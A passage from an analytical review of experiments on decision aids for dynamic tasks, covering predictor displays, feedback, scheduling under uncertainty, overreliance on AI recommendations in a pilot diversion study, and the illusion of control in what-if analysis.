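In *Decision Support Within Complex Systems*, Bois tested whether giving students the rule would help. He recruited 150 students at the University at Albany. Only some received a card with the rule on it, presented as the advice of a reputable economic consultant. Some had the original instructions, and others had a new on-screen tutorial that taught them how to read the game board and what balance, or equilibrium, means in this economy, and tested them on equilibrium as they went. Everyone played one practice game before the two that counted.

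Both the rule and the tutorial significantly improved the average score over the two games. In separate analyses of each game, the rule had a significant effect only in the second, and the tutorial had no significant effect in either.

These gains were small compared with what players could have gained by following the rule. The typical average was still about 550, even though about half of the players had the card. The best player averaged about 72, close to the result of following the rule. Some players threw the card away or stopped using it partway through.

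The benefit was concentrated among the half of the players who later agreed strongly that they had done their best. Among the others, neither the card nor the tutorial made a significant difference. Bois concludes that low motivation can hide the effect of an aid, which is plausible because he did not pay the participants. However, the players rated their effort after seeing their scores, and people who have just done well may find it easier to say they tried hard. The players who said they had done their best also knew more about the game, scoring 60% on a knowledge test against 50% for the rest, so motivation may not have been the only difference.

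Bois also removed 12 players who had scored above 4,000 in either game because they may not have understood the task. Instructions are partly meant to help such people, so the remaining players are not quite the group that an aid would have to serve.

Richardson and Rohrbaugh had earlier displayed the important cues on the screen. According to Bois, half of their players improved and half did worse. Hsiao and Richardson add that the players who improved made decisions that a linear formula could predict, which the lens model calls consistency. This suggests that the display helped players who settled on a way of using it and distracted those who did not.

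### An explanation to understand

In Hsiao and Richardson's review, teaching people a decision rule improved performance in nearly all the experiments that tried it, but teaching them how the system worked had mixed results.

How the delays are explained also matters. Brehmer (1995) found that simply telling people about the delays beforehand did not help. But in experiments by Berry and Broadbent (1988) and Wang (1994), people did better after learning how the system was built and how the delays worked. The tank's operator would therefore probably need to be told both that there is a delay and that the pending heat should be subtracted.

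Advice from other players can also help, depending on which part of their practice it comes from. Stanley and colleagues (1989) gave people transcripts of what experienced players had said while controlling a system. Only transcripts from the whole of a player's practice or from its final stage helped.

After instruction, people often controlled a system better but could not answer more questions about it. Hsiao and Richardson suggest that people may be able to perform well without the knowledge these questions test, or that written questions fail to measure what they have learned.

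Gary and Wood, in *Testing the Effects of a System Dynamics Decision Aid*, found something closer to the reverse. In their experiment, 99 business students managed the launch of a new product over ten simulated years. Some had a simple version, in which they ran a monopoly and set price and production capacity. Others faced a competitor and also set marketing spending.

In each version, about half of the students had a causal diagram whose arrows showed which variables influenced which. Clicking on an arrow opened a short explanation. These students did exercises to get used to the diagram and could use it for the first 120 decisions. They then took a knowledge test and made another 120 decisions without the diagram.

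The students with the diagram understood the system significantly better, especially in the simple version. Students who understood it better also earned more profit afterwards. But Gary and Wood found no significant link between having the diagram and later performance.

The diagram may still have raised profit slightly by improving students' knowledge, as Gary and Wood note. That analysis compared students with the same level of knowledge, so it shows only that the diagram had no effect on profit beyond any effect it had through knowledge. But knowledge may have predicted profit because abler students did better at both. Gary and Wood had planned to control for ability using university admissions scores, but too many scores were missing.

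The diagram also took effort to read. Students rated its difficulty at 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 9, and having it did not make the task feel significantly easier. Gary and Wood suggest starting people with a much simpler diagram and adding detail as they learn. Another reason may be that an arrow from price to demand shows the direction of an effect but not its size or timing, and a manager needs to know all three to set next quarter's price.

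### Help from a person, before and during the task

Unlike a card or a diagram, a human adviser can see what someone has misunderstood. In *Yes we can*, Qudrat-Ullah (2014) tested this kind of help, called facilitation, which covers any information, strategies or rules of thumb that a facilitator gives to people working in a simulation. One group received help before the task, another before and during it, and a third before, during and after it.

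Qudrat-Ullah judged people on their performance, their knowledge of the system's structure, their rules of thumb and their ability to apply what they had learned to another task. People who had help before, during and after the task did best, followed by those who had help before and during it. Contrary to his expectation, people who had help only beforehand performed poorly.

This fits the software experiment, in which people who could consult information at every decision did better than people who had only been trained. But each of Qudrat-Ullah's groups received everything the previous group had plus more, so the best group may have done well because it received the most help, regardless of when it came. To separate timing from quantity, an experiment would have to give everyone the same amount of help and vary only when people received it.

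### Was outcome feedback tested fairly?

Outcome feedback has come last in most of these comparisons, but Hsiao argues that researchers have tested a poor version of it. A weather forecaster who learns that it rained also learns which forecast they should have made. A player in a microworld learns only what their own decision led to, not how good a result was possible or which decision would have achieved it.

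Hsiao also notes that players in these experiments always see their results, because seeing them is part of what makes the task dynamic. Researchers have therefore seldom tested outcome feedback as a separate aid, and Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid's experiment is the only formal test he mentions.

He proposed an experiment with the beer game, a simulated supply chain. One group would see only their own results. A second would also see the results of a computer player, presented as their best competitor, and a third would see the competitor's orders as well. The computer player would count the beer already on its way when deciding how much to order. Each group would play at two levels of difficulty, because an aid can seem useless when a task is so easy that nobody needs help or so hard that no help is enough.

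The tank example shows why a competitor's orders might matter more than their results. Suppose the competitor has the correct predictor display. At minute 5, the unaided operator seems to be ahead, with a tank at the target of 10 degrees while the competitor's is at only 7.5. But by then the unaided operator has ordered 22.5 degrees of heat, and the competitor slightly less than 10. Anyone who compared the orders could see that the unaided operator's tank was likely to overshoot the target.

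Although a real plant has no perfect competitor to copy, Hsiao's suggestion is more practical than it seems, because companies sometimes learn what their competitors decided and how it turned out, if only after a long delay. A plant could compare one shift's control actions with those of another shift that handled a similar upset well. The aid would then provide more than outcome feedback, because showing people what a better player decided is close to giving them advice.

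Researchers can also make outcome feedback more useful without giving people the correct answer. Neth, Khemlani and Gray (2008), in *Feedback design for the control of a dynamic multitasking system*, distinguish feedback about long-term success from feedback that helps people choose their next action. They compared a score that accumulated from the start with one that covered only the system's most recent state. People improved with practice under both scores, but they did better with the recent one and looked at it more.

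A running average hides the effect of the latest action. After 100 seconds, if a level falls to half its target for one second, the average drops by only half a percentage point. A score for the last second alone would drop by 50 points, and the person could see the problem at once.

Actions in this task had visible effects quickly. A score for the latest minute would be much less useful to the tank's operator because of the dead time.

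### When the aid is taken away

People who perform well with an aid may not have learned anything, as the experiments on training with predictors also showed. Researchers test whether people have learned by removing the aid and checking how they perform.

Langley (1995), in *Building Cognitive Feedback into a Microworld Learning Environment*, studied cognitive feedback with 64 postgraduate management students at the University of Westminster in London. The students took the role of a group of independent oil producers in a model that researchers had developed with planners at Shell. In each of six games, they decided how much new production capacity to approve each simulated year for 25 years, aiming to earn as much profit as possible.

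All participants saw their results. One group of about 16 received nothing else. A second could also click through a diagram of the industry's causes and effects. A third had screens that helped with the decision, including a table of recommended capacity for different oil prices and required rates of return. The last group had both the diagram and the decision screens. Langley removed these extra screens after the third game.

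The groups with cognitive feedback did better in the first three games, and the group with the decision screens did best in the first two. By the sixth game, all four groups performed about equally well.

The gap closed mostly because the group without aids caught up. Its performance rose steadily over the six games, while the others' levelled off or slipped slightly. Students who had used the causal diagram roughly held their average level after it was removed, but those who had used the decision screens declined. This is probably because the table had been working out the answer for them, so they had no method of their own once it was gone, whereas students who had studied the diagram could remember some of it.

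The students had also nearly stopped reading the screens before Langley removed them. They spent an average of 7.2 minutes on the screens in the first game and only 1.4 in the third, so removing the screens was not a severe test of whether the students depended on them.

There are other reasons for caution. Students worked unsupervised over two weeks, and the first game took one of them 53 seconds and another more than 16 hours. Their grades depended on their written logs, not on how well they played. Langley reports a negative F value, which is impossible, for his main test of the early advantage, and the test appears to treat each student's six games as if six different people had played them. No group kept the aids throughout (Langley was adding one when he wrote), so the experiment cannot show whether the aided groups would have kept improving.

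Gary and Wood describe a similar pattern in a 2004 experiment by Langley and Morecroft. People who had used a causal map kept their gains when they no longer had it, but people who had never had one performed almost as well by the later games.

The 2005 water-plant experiment is more encouraging, since feedforward improved retention as well as learning. Advice given beforehand may help retention because people have to manage without it from the first decision. In the software experiment, too, the trained group had to rely on what they remembered when they outperformed people with outcome feedback alone.

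A benefit that lasts after the aid is removed matters most when the aid is meant for training. A control room can keep a diagram or a rule on the screen permanently, and its operators don't get six attempts at the same emergency in which to catch up without an aid. Langley's first game is therefore more relevant to them than his sixth, and in that game the students who had help with the decision itself did best.

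## What happens when the forecast is wrong

A forecast can be wrong because the model misrepresents the plant, because something unexpected happens, or because people don't act as assumed. These errors look alike on the screen, where the plant departs from the predicted curve in each case, but they need different remedies.

Engineers can improve a poor model by comparing it with the plant, but they can do much less about an unforeseen disturbance. Suppose the tank has the correct predictor display, and cold water lowers its temperature by 4 degrees at minute 6. The three-minute forecasts shown at minutes 3, 4 and 5 were all 4 degrees too high, and a better model of the heater would not have changed that. The next forecast starts from the colder reading and is right again.

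A forecast that makes a wrong assumption about future actions can still be useful. For example, the display that assumed no more orders after the first 5 degrees showed the tank still at 5 degrees at minute 10. The operator saw that this was too cold and ordered more, and the tank reached 9.9. The forecast missed by almost 5 degrees, but it gave the operator a good reason to act. Similarly, an operator who responds to every overflow warning may never see one come true. To judge such a forecast fairly, engineers have to work out what would have happened if its assumption had held. The same applies when a forecast leaves out the reactions of an automatic controller.

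Many real tasks combine all three problems. Goillau describes a predictor display that Brigham considered in 1972 for bringing supertankers alongside a jetty. Brigham thought it was not yet feasible because the model would have to include the ship's motion, engines and helm as well as the tugs, wind, tide and undercurrents, and nobody could measure many of these precisely. The forecast could be wrong because the model misrepresents the ship's motion, because a gust of wind disturbs the ship, or because the people controlling the tugs do something unexpected.

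### The tank with a faulty predictor

Now suppose the display's model counts only half of the heater's true effect. The thermometer is accurate and nothing disturbs the tank. The operator still orders half the difference between the target and the predicted temperature:

P(t) = T(t) + ½ × [u(t−1) + u(t−2) + u(t−3)], and u(t) = ½ × (10 − P(t))

| Minute | Temperature | Heat on its way from earlier orders | Predicted temperature in three minutes | Actual temperature three minutes later | New order |
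|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 8.75 | 4.38 | 8.75 | 2.81 |
| 3 | 0 | 11.56 | 5.78 | 11.56 | 2.11 |
| 4 | 5 | 8.67 | 9.34 | 13.67 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 8.75 | 5.25 | 11.38 | 14 | −0.69 |
| 6 | 11.56 | 1.75 | 12.44 | 13.32 | −1.22 |
| 7 | 13.67 | −1.58 | 12.88 | 12.1 | −1.44 |
| 8 | 14 | −3.35 | 12.33 | 10.65 | −1.16 |

With the faulty predictor, the temperature peaks at 14 degrees, dips to about 8.6 at minute 14 and then settles. With a correct predictor it never went above 10, and with no predictor it first peaked at 22.5. The faulty display is still better than none because its forecast includes some of the heat on its way.

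The damage from the fault depends on how boldly the operator uses the display. Ordering a correction for the whole remaining error every minute is safe with a correct predictor, but with the faulty one it would take the tank to 18.75 degrees. The cautious operator with no display, who ordered a correction for only a fifth of the error, overshot by about 2 degrees. A faulty predictor can therefore lead to a worse result for someone who would have been careful without it.

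The opposite error, overestimating the heater's effect, does less harm here. If the model assumes twice the true effect, the operator keeps stopping too early. The tank reaches 5 degrees at minute 4, 7.5 at minute 8 and 8.75 at minute 12, and it never overshoots. Where overheating is dangerous and slowness only costs money, designers might reasonably prefer a model that overestimates.

Dead time delays the evidence of a wrong forecast as much as it delays the effect of an order, so the operator sees no sign of the fault until minute 4, when the thermometer reads 5 instead of the 2.5 forecast three minutes earlier. By then the operator has ordered 13.67 degrees of heat. Even if the operator understood the fault immediately and ordered only cooling, the tank would still reach 13.67 at minute 7.

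### How errors grow and spread

Errors usually grow with the prediction span, at a rate that depends on their cause. Suppose the operator has been ordering 5 degrees of heating every minute and keeps doing so. The faulty model is then 2.5 degrees too low one minute ahead, 7.5 too low three minutes ahead and 25 too low ten minutes ahead. Errors from random disturbances grow more slowly because the disturbances partly cancel out. If independent disturbances typically push the temperature up or down by 1 degree each minute, the typical error is 1.7 degrees after three minutes and 3.2 after ten.

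An error in the starting reading can shrink or grow, depending on the system. In the tank it stays the same. More generally, if the system multiplies any deviation by a each minute, an error e in the starting reading becomes:

e(t+h) = aʰ × e(t)

If a tank loses a fifth of its excess heat each minute (a = 0.8), an error of 1 degree falls to 0.11 degrees after ten minutes. In an unstable system with a = 1.2, the same error grows to 6.2 degrees.

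Restarting the model from fresh readings stops errors from building up across forecasts. But the far end of each new curve is still less reliable than the near end, and a plain line doesn't show the operator this. According to Goillau, people in Rouse's air traffic experiment who used long predictions wasted time correcting distant errors that would never have occurred.

Studies disagree about whether a cruder model shortens the prediction span. Kelley found in an early study that it does, as one might expect, but Bernotat and Widlok found that the useful span grew by a few seconds as they simplified the extrapolation. Goillau's two-meter experiment gave some support to Bernotat and Widlok. He suggests that a crude predictor may respond so slowly that it filters out some of the noise, which would make its long forecasts steadier without making them accurate.

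In a coupled system, one wrong number in the model can make several forecasts wrong. Suppose a tank holds 100 litres at 60 °C, and the operator opens a valve that adds 10 litres a minute at 20 °C. The flow rate in the model is half the true value. After four minutes the tank holds 140 litres at 48.6 °C, but the model predicts 120 litres at 53.3 °C.

If a reaction in the tank doubles in speed with every 10-degree rise, the model also overestimates its speed by about 39%. If the reaction gives off heat, the model overestimates that heat too, and the temperature forecast becomes even less accurate. An operator who noticed only the temperature error might blame the heater. Adjusting the heater in the model could make the temperature forecast look right for a while, but the level forecast would still be wrong.

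### Scheduling when arrivals are uncertain

The steelworks trial described earlier failed partly because ingots did not arrive on time. Laios studied the same problem in the laboratory in the 1970s. According to Goillau, Laios simulated a small set of soaking pits and asked people to produce a hot ingot every five time units. His participants were all male postgraduates in science and engineering.

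Laios measured the uncertainty of arrival times in bits. If an ingot is equally likely to arrive at any of several times, each extra bit doubles the number of possible times. Zero bits means the arrival time is certain, 3.4 bits means about 11 possible times, and 4.4 bits means about 21.

He first had 12 people schedule ingots without a planning aid at these three levels. They did significantly worse with 3.4 bits of uncertainty than with none, but no worse with 4.4 bits than with 3.4. People therefore get worse under uncertainty even when they have no forecast to mislead them, which matters for judging the aid. Most other experiments on unaided decisions had similar results. Rapoport found in 1966 that performance fell by half when the task included a random element, but Ebert could not reproduce the effect in a more complex scheduling problem in 1972.

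Laios then added a what-if display that let people try out allocations up to 35 time units ahead. When arrival times were certain, it significantly improved eight people's schedules, and Goillau puts the reduction in scheduling errors at 75%. People planned well ahead instead of dealing with one ingot at a time.

When Laios repeated the experiment with moderate uncertainty, people used the planning display a lot and their average scores were better with it, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant. Laios concluded that aids designed for predictable conditions may be of little use in uncertain ones. The result is weak evidence for this, because scores varied so much between people that a small experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. It also doesn't show that uncertainty reduced the benefit, which would require directly comparing the gains in the two experiments.

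In his last experiment, Laios tried different ways of showing the uncertainty. Eight people scheduled ingots with a display that combined the planning aid with a numerical estimate of each arrival time, and with one that showed the interval in which the ingot might arrive. They did significantly better with the intervals. Laios thought this was partly because they became better at holding an ingot back to keep the output steady.

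The experiment showed that an interval was better than a single estimate. Goillau describes no comparison with unaided scheduling, so we can't tell whether the intervals restored the benefit lost to uncertainty. Laios also used Bayesian mathematics to make the intervals about 20% narrower, but this made no significant difference, and the average score was slightly worse.

### More uncertainty, better schedules

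Goillau continued this work in the experiment with 36 students and four simulated furnaces. His display showed each possible arrival as a row of crosses under the time scale, with one cross for each minute when the ingot might arrive. Every ten minutes, the display added new arrivals and shortened the existing rows.

Each student worked at three levels of uncertainty. For an ingot due in 25 minutes, the arrival time was about as uncertain as a choice among 2, 8 or 32 possible minutes. Goillau covered part of the screen with cardboard to vary how far ahead students could see. Twelve students saw 35 minutes ahead, another twelve 20 minutes, and the last twelve 10. The score measured how far the gaps between finished ingots differed from five minutes, adjusted for the best result possible given when the ingots arrived.

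Scheduling errors rose significantly from low to moderate uncertainty, as expected. They then fell significantly at high uncertainty, to about the same level as when arrivals were almost certain. The students also tried out the most plans at moderate uncertainty, when their schedules were worst.

Goillau's explanation is that students with moderately reliable information kept planning around it and then had to revise their plans. When the information was very poor, they planned less far ahead, relied on simple rules, and used the display mainly to remind themselves what was in each furnace. One student said, "under High uncertainty I just had to wait and see". Some students found moderate uncertainty the most confusing.

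That is plausible, and it suggests that a forecast may do most harm when it is accurate enough for people to plan around but too inaccurate for their plans to work. However, each level of uncertainty had its own pattern of arrivals, so the trial with moderate uncertainty may simply have been the hardest to schedule. The score adjusted for the best possible result in each pattern, but not for how hard that result was to find. To rule this out, Goillau would have had to use each pattern at every level of uncertainty.

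Seeing further ahead significantly reduced errors only when uncertainty was low. In that condition, average errors were about 40% higher with 10 minutes visible than with 35. At moderate and high uncertainty, average errors were lowest with 20 minutes visible, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Everyone in the experiment had the planning aid, so the results don't show whether they would have done better without it.

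### When the delay itself varies

The predictor for lunar driving had to allow for only a fixed delay, and a delay that keeps changing is harder to predict. In a Virginia Tech experiment reported in *Effect of variable transmission delays with a prediction cue on operator performance*, 12 people steered a simulated space vehicle towards a docking. The delay always averaged 2.5 seconds, but it was either constant or varied by up to 0.25, 0.5 or 1 second either way. Each person made three attempts with a predictor and three without at each of these four levels of variation.

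People used more fuel and found the task harder as the delay became more variable. The approximate predictor did not significantly help. According to the study, the task may have been too easy to need a predictor, or people may have lacked confidence in it because they could see it was not completely accurate.

People may have ignored the predictor, or they may have used it and been misled. Suppose a vehicle moves at 10 centimetres a second and its predictor assumes a delay of 2.5 seconds. If the delay is really 3.5 seconds, the predicted position is 10 centimetres out, which may matter a great deal in the last metre before docking. Designers should give people reasons to trust a predictor if it was helpful and they ignored it, but more trust would make things worse if they followed a bad one. Fuel, time and error scores alone can't show which happened.

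### Measuring overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance is following an aid when it is wrong and one would have done better without it. Underreliance is rejecting an aid that would have helped. Zhang (2025), in the Munich dissertation *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, explains how researchers usually measure them. An AI system recommends an answer, a person makes the final decision, and the researchers count how often people accept wrong recommendations and reject correct ones.

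Both counts are necessary, because an experimenter can reduce overreliance just by making people suspicious. Suppose people make 100 choices between two options, and the aid recommends the right one 80 times:

| Person | Wrong advice followed, out of 20 | Right advice rejected, out of 80 | Correct decisions, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the aid | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Rejects one recommendation in five at random | 16 | 16 | 68 |
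| Rejects half the wrong advice and little of the right advice | 10 | 4 | 86 |

Neither a person who always follows advice nor one who rejects it at random can tell good advice from bad. The person who rejects it at random relies on wrong advice less often, but also makes fewer correct decisions.

Zhang points out that judging reliance by outcomes can be unfair to a sensible person. It may be reasonable to follow a system that is nearly always right, even when it fails. Chance also affects the outcome. If two loan applicants have identical records but only one repays, the same recommendation is right for one and wrong for the other. Fok and Weld therefore propose judging reliance by whether the person could have expected the AI to do better than they would. This definition is fairer, but it is often unclear how to apply it in an experiment.

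Reliance on a predicted curve is even harder to measure, because the operator does not simply accept or reject it. In the tank, one operator followed a faulty predictor's forecast, which would count as overreliance under the usual measure. But the temperature peaked at 14 degrees, compared with 22.5 without the display, so even the faulty display helped this operator. The cautious operator would have kept the peak to about 12 degrees without a display, so following the same forecast to 14 would be overreliance. To measure reliance on a predictor, researchers would have to compare what the same people do with a correct forecast, a faulty one and none.

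### Do people notice a bad forecast?

Some bad forecasts are obvious, like the erratic path in Goillau's simulated reactor. The faulty predictor in the tank is harder to notice because its curve is smooth, moves in the right direction after every order, and at minute 4 shows the temperature approaching the target.

Goillau summarises an account by Rasmussen in which skilled operators have a mental model of the plant, largely without being aware of it. When the plant does not behave as this model predicts, they usually notice and start to think about the problem deliberately. If that is right, an operator who gets every expectation from a display may have no expectations of their own to check it against.

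*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2024) reviews research on how people judge AI advice. Even when nobody tells them whether an AI was right, people can adjust how much they rely on it by checking its advice in cases where they are confident of their own answer. This suggests that operators can best test a predictor on routine plant movements that an experienced operator can already foresee. This check helps less in an unusual emergency, when the operator has few confident expectations and the model may be least accurate.

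Zhang's findings are consistent with this. In experiments on simple tasks with ordinary users, people were especially likely to follow wrong AI recommendations when decisions were difficult. An explanation is not much use to someone who doesn't know enough to check it, and explanations that showed which features of the case had influenced the AI reduced overreliance in easy decisions but not in hard ones.

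People can also trust an aid too little after seeing it fail. In a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes preferred human judgement, even though the algorithm was better on average. But they chose only once and did not learn the outcome. Steyvers and Kumar contrast this with later experiments in which people could accept or reject advice many times. In one, by Tejeda and colleagues, people took account of their own confidence, the AI's stated confidence and its overall accuracy, and their choices were close to the best possible.

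### Hints instead of recommendations

A display that tells people what to do may discourage them from considering anything else. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) proposed helping people while they are still assessing the situation. They tested the idea with 32 professional airline pilots who had to choose another airport when they could not reach their destination.

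The pilots used a flight simulator with a tablet beside it. In every version, the tablet showed a table of nearby airports with their runways, weather, flying time and fuel left on arrival. Eight pilots had only this table. For another eight, the AI ranked the airports in an emergency and recommended up to three. A third group of eight got no recommendations, but the system highlighted possible problems, such as crosswind or a wet runway, throughout the flight. The last eight had these hints in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency. The "AI" was a scoring formula the researchers had tuned by hand, but the pilots could not easily tell how it worked.

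In the scenario designed to test overreliance, a power cut closed Hamburg airport. The system recommended Hanover, a common alternative, but did not account for the other aircraft that would also be heading there. Zhang and colleagues had told the pilots that the AI considered only what was in the table. They counted a pilot as overreliant if he or she chose Hanover without considering the traffic.

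| Version of the system | Pilots who overlooked the traffic | p-value compared with the table alone |
|---|---|---|
| Table alone | 1 of 8 | |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 0.02 |
| Hints | 4 of 8 | 0.14 |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 | 0.28 |

Recommendations significantly increased the number of pilots who overlooked the traffic. The increases with hints were not significant, as Zhang and colleagues had hoped, but they compared each version only with the plain table, not with the other versions. Six of 8 pilots overlooked the traffic with recommendations and 4 of 8 with hints, which is weak evidence that hints are less misleading. If the two were equally misleading, a difference at least this large in favour of hints would still appear about 30% of the time. For the combined version, the figure is about 16%.

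The hints could mislead pilots too. The system marked slightly wet runways in red at Berlin and some other airports. Pilots knew these runways were usable, but many found the colour hard to ignore. One who chose to look at Hanover explained that red "doesn't look so good". With the plain table, pilots mentioned the wet runways briefly or not at all. Pilots who asked also learned that the airline preferred Hanover, Berlin and Düsseldorf, so the AI was not the only thing in Hanover's favour.

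The pilots' responses to the recommendations are more suggestive than the comparison between groups. Three of the eight pilots in the recommendation group initially ignored the recommendations and thought of their own options. Two of these three considered the traffic, and none of the other five did. The numbers are tiny, and the pilots who ignored the advice may have been more careful to begin with, but we would expect this pattern if recommendations narrow people's thinking.

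All four groups in this experiment saw the flying time and remaining fuel that would result from a choice. The hints mostly pointed out constraints at the airports, not the consequences of a choice, so the experiment was not a proper test of displayed consequences against recommendations. Still, the pilots who had the time and fuel figures without any AI evaluation were the least likely to overlook the traffic, which is encouraging for displays that show consequences and leave the judgement to the person. A proper test would also need a group without those figures, and one whose forecasts of time or fuel were sometimes wrong.

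The AI did save time after an engine failure, when pilots with any of its three versions chose an airport 85 to 119 seconds sooner on average than pilots with the plain table. Zhang and colleagues had expected hints to take longer than recommendations but found no sign of this. Some pilots said double-checking a recommendation could slow them down. When Hamburg closed, there was little time pressure, and the versions did not differ reliably in speed.

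### What displayed uncertainty, practice and feedback change

Laios's arrival intervals suggest that people can use displayed uncertainty well. A display for the tank could draw one curve for the heater at full strength and another for half strength. At minute 4 of the faulty run, the lower curve would end at 9.3 degrees and the upper one at 13.7, so the operator would see that the tank might already be on course to overshoot.

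Two curves also let the operator choose which risk to take. Keeping the upper curve at or below the target avoids overheating the tank with either heater, but a weak heater will take longer to reach 10 degrees. Raising the lower curve to the target heats the tank sooner if the heater is weak, but overshoots if it is not.

In studies of AI advice, people have also relied on recommendations more appropriately when the AI displayed its confidence. Zhang and colleagues add that this works only if the confidence matches how often the AI is right, which is difficult to achieve. The range around a forecast also covers only the sources of uncertainty its designers considered. A range around the fuel forecast for Hanover would not have helped a pilot who had forgotten about the traffic.

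Another remedy is to make people commit to an initial decision before they see the recommendation. This reduces overreliance, but people dislike it, and they get no help while they work out the answer. It also takes time, which control room operators may not have. Several pilots in the diversion experiment nonetheless suggested something similar. One compared it to a captain not naming a preferred airport so that the first officer can suggest one independently.

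Practice alone does not reliably help. Zhang found that overreliance increased after repeated use of an AI, but people in Tejeda's experiment learned to rely on advice selectively. Both results are plausible because repeated use can make an aid familiar without teaching people when it fails. Steyvers and Kumar conclude that people understand an AI better when they learn the consequences of relying on it.

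Operators of slow plants may learn late that a forecast was wrong, and their own actions can hide the error. One solution would be to store every forecast with the future orders it was based on. Afterwards, the computer could rerun the model from the same starting point with the orders the operator actually gave. If the new curve matches what the plant did, the original forecast was wrong only because the operator gave different orders. If it doesn't, either the model was wrong or something disturbed the plant. An error that recurs whenever the operator uses the heater suggests a fault in the model, while one that appears on a single afternoon is more likely to come from a disturbance. Operators could then see which kinds of forecast had been reliable, including the ones they had prevented from coming true.

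## Why people overrate what-if analysis

People who use what-if analysis often believe that it improves their decisions when it doesn't. The analysis can fail to help even when the simulator forecasts every plan correctly, for example because the user never tries the good plans.

*What-if analysis and the illusion of control* (Davis, Kottemann and Remus, 1991) describes a simulated production-scheduling task in which about half of the participants did better with what-if analysis and the rest did worse. All except one said it had helped them, and people kept this belief even after seeing results that showed they had done worse with it.

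### Control over a model

Davis and his colleagues explain this as an illusion of control, an expectation of success higher than the circumstances warrant. The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who reported in 1975 that people who chose their own lottery ticket were more reluctant to sell or exchange it than people who received one at random. This suggested that choosing a ticket made them feel more likely to win.

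What-if analysis gives people much more to do than pick a ticket. They enter a decision, see the predicted result change at once, and try again until the number improves. They do control the model, and the hypothesis is that their feeling of control carries over to the real outcome, which also depends on things they can't control, such as customer demand. This would inflate their belief in the tool.

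In the tank, for example, an operator with a simulator can change the later part of the predicted curve with every trial order, but can't stop the heat already on its way.

### Two production-planning experiments

Davis and Kottemann tested the idea further in *User Perceptions of Decision Support Effectiveness* (1994). In this kind of production-planning task, the manager of a simulated factory decides how much to make and how many workers to employ without knowing exactly what customers will order. The manager has to balance the costs of hiring and laying off workers, of overtime or idle time when the workforce doesn't match the output, and of holding too much stock or running short.

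In the first experiment, 45 managers had a mean cost of $2.68 million with what-if analysis and $2.87 million without it. The difference was not significant. The tool helped 26 of them, but 39 believed it had. After seeing their results, 14 of the 19 who had done worse with the tool still believed it had helped.

The gap between the 26 managers who had lower costs with the tool and the 39 who said it helped is weaker evidence of an illusion than it looks. If every manager had correctly judged that the tool gave them a 58% chance of a lower cost, all 45 should have said it helped, and 19 would have been wrong.

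The 14 who held on to their belief are harder to explain away, although they may not have been as stubborn as they seem. If they meant that the tool had lowered their cost in the experiment, they were mistaken. If they meant that it was useful in general, one bad result gave them little reason to change their minds. For example, a manager might see an 80% chance that the tool improves a person's result 60% of the time, and a 20% chance that it does so only 40% of the time. After one worse result, the manager should still be 73% sure that the higher rate is the right one.

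The experiment also can't show that the tool was useless. The managers' costs varied so much that a real saving could easily have gone undetected. As a rough guide, when an observed difference is not significant, a true difference twice as large fits the data about as well as no difference. In this experiment, that would be a saving of $0.38 million, or 13% of the unaided cost.

These results also don't show that what-if analysis helps some people and harms others. If a tool makes no difference and performance varies by chance, about half of its users will do better with it and half worse. A split at least as uneven as 26 to 19 would occur more than a third of the time. Researchers would have to test each person several times with the tool and several times without it to find out whether the same people reliably gain or lose.

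In the second experiment, 52 students averaged $6.6 million in costs. Following a simple decision rule would have reduced that average to $0.47 million, about a fourteenth as much. A few disasters can dominate an average like this, but the gap is so large that many students must have missed big savings, and what-if analysis did not lead people to them.

Showing the students the rule's results changed their beliefs but not their use of the rule. Similarly, some of Bois's players threw away a card with a very good rule on it. One explanation is that following a rule leaves people with nothing to control. They may also have doubted that the rule would keep working, or expected to do better next time.

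In the second experiment, correcting people's belief that what-if analysis improved their performance did not change what they did. This complicates the account that Davis and colleagues gave in 1991. They warned that people could keep using what-if analysis when it doesn't help them, because other research had found that people accept tools they believe improve their performance.

Kottemann, Davis and Remus (1994) also studied both performance and beliefs in *Computer-Assisted Decision Making*. Later researchers cite their work as evidence that people overestimate the benefits of decision aids, especially aids that involve them actively. But the three papers share most of their authors, so they don't independently confirm one another.

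### Would a longer look-ahead have helped?

A what-if tool can be harmful if it doesn't simulate far enough ahead, because some decisions cost money now and save it later. Suppose a factory has just enough workers to make the 100 units a month that its customers order, and demand then rises permanently to 120. The manager could hire two workers for a one-off $5,000, or have the existing workers make the extra 20 units in overtime for an additional $2,000 a month. The factory could also fall 20 units further behind each month and pay a monthly penalty of $60 for every unit it owes. The table shows the total extra cost of each plan.

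| Plan | After 1 month | After 2 months | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire two workers | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Use overtime | $2,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| Fall behind | $1,200 | $3,600 | $7,200 | $25,200 |

With a tool that looks one or two months ahead, falling behind seems best and hiring seems worst. At three months, the order reverses. Rerunning a one-month tool every month does not help. The manager would choose to fall behind each time, because a unit of overtime costs $100 and owing a unit for another month costs only $60.

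A short look-ahead could also explain why people overrate what-if tools. A manager who tried hiring, then overtime, then falling behind would see the predicted cost drop from $5,000 to $2,000 to $1,200. Each attempt would look like an improvement, but the manager would end up with the plan that costs the most in the long run. The manager could overrate the tool by trusting its predicted costs, without any illusion of control.

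Davis and Kottemann's results therefore apply to tools with the same look-ahead as theirs. A tool with a longer look-ahead might have done better, but it would also have depended more on the demand forecast. If demand in the example had gone back to 100 units after a month, overtime would have been the right choice, and hiring would have cost at least $3,000 more. In Goillau's furnace experiment, too, seeing further ahead reduced errors only when people knew fairly accurately when the ingots would arrive.

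Longer plans are also harder to search. Researchers could give people the same planning task with tools that simulate one, three and six periods ahead, and ask each time how much they think the tool helped. If simulating further ahead lowered costs but didn't change people's opinions of the tool, those opinions would have little to do with performance.

### Picking the plan that looks best

Comparing many plans can also lead people to expect too much. Every prediction contains some error, so the plan with the best predicted outcome tends to be one whose errors make it look better than it is.

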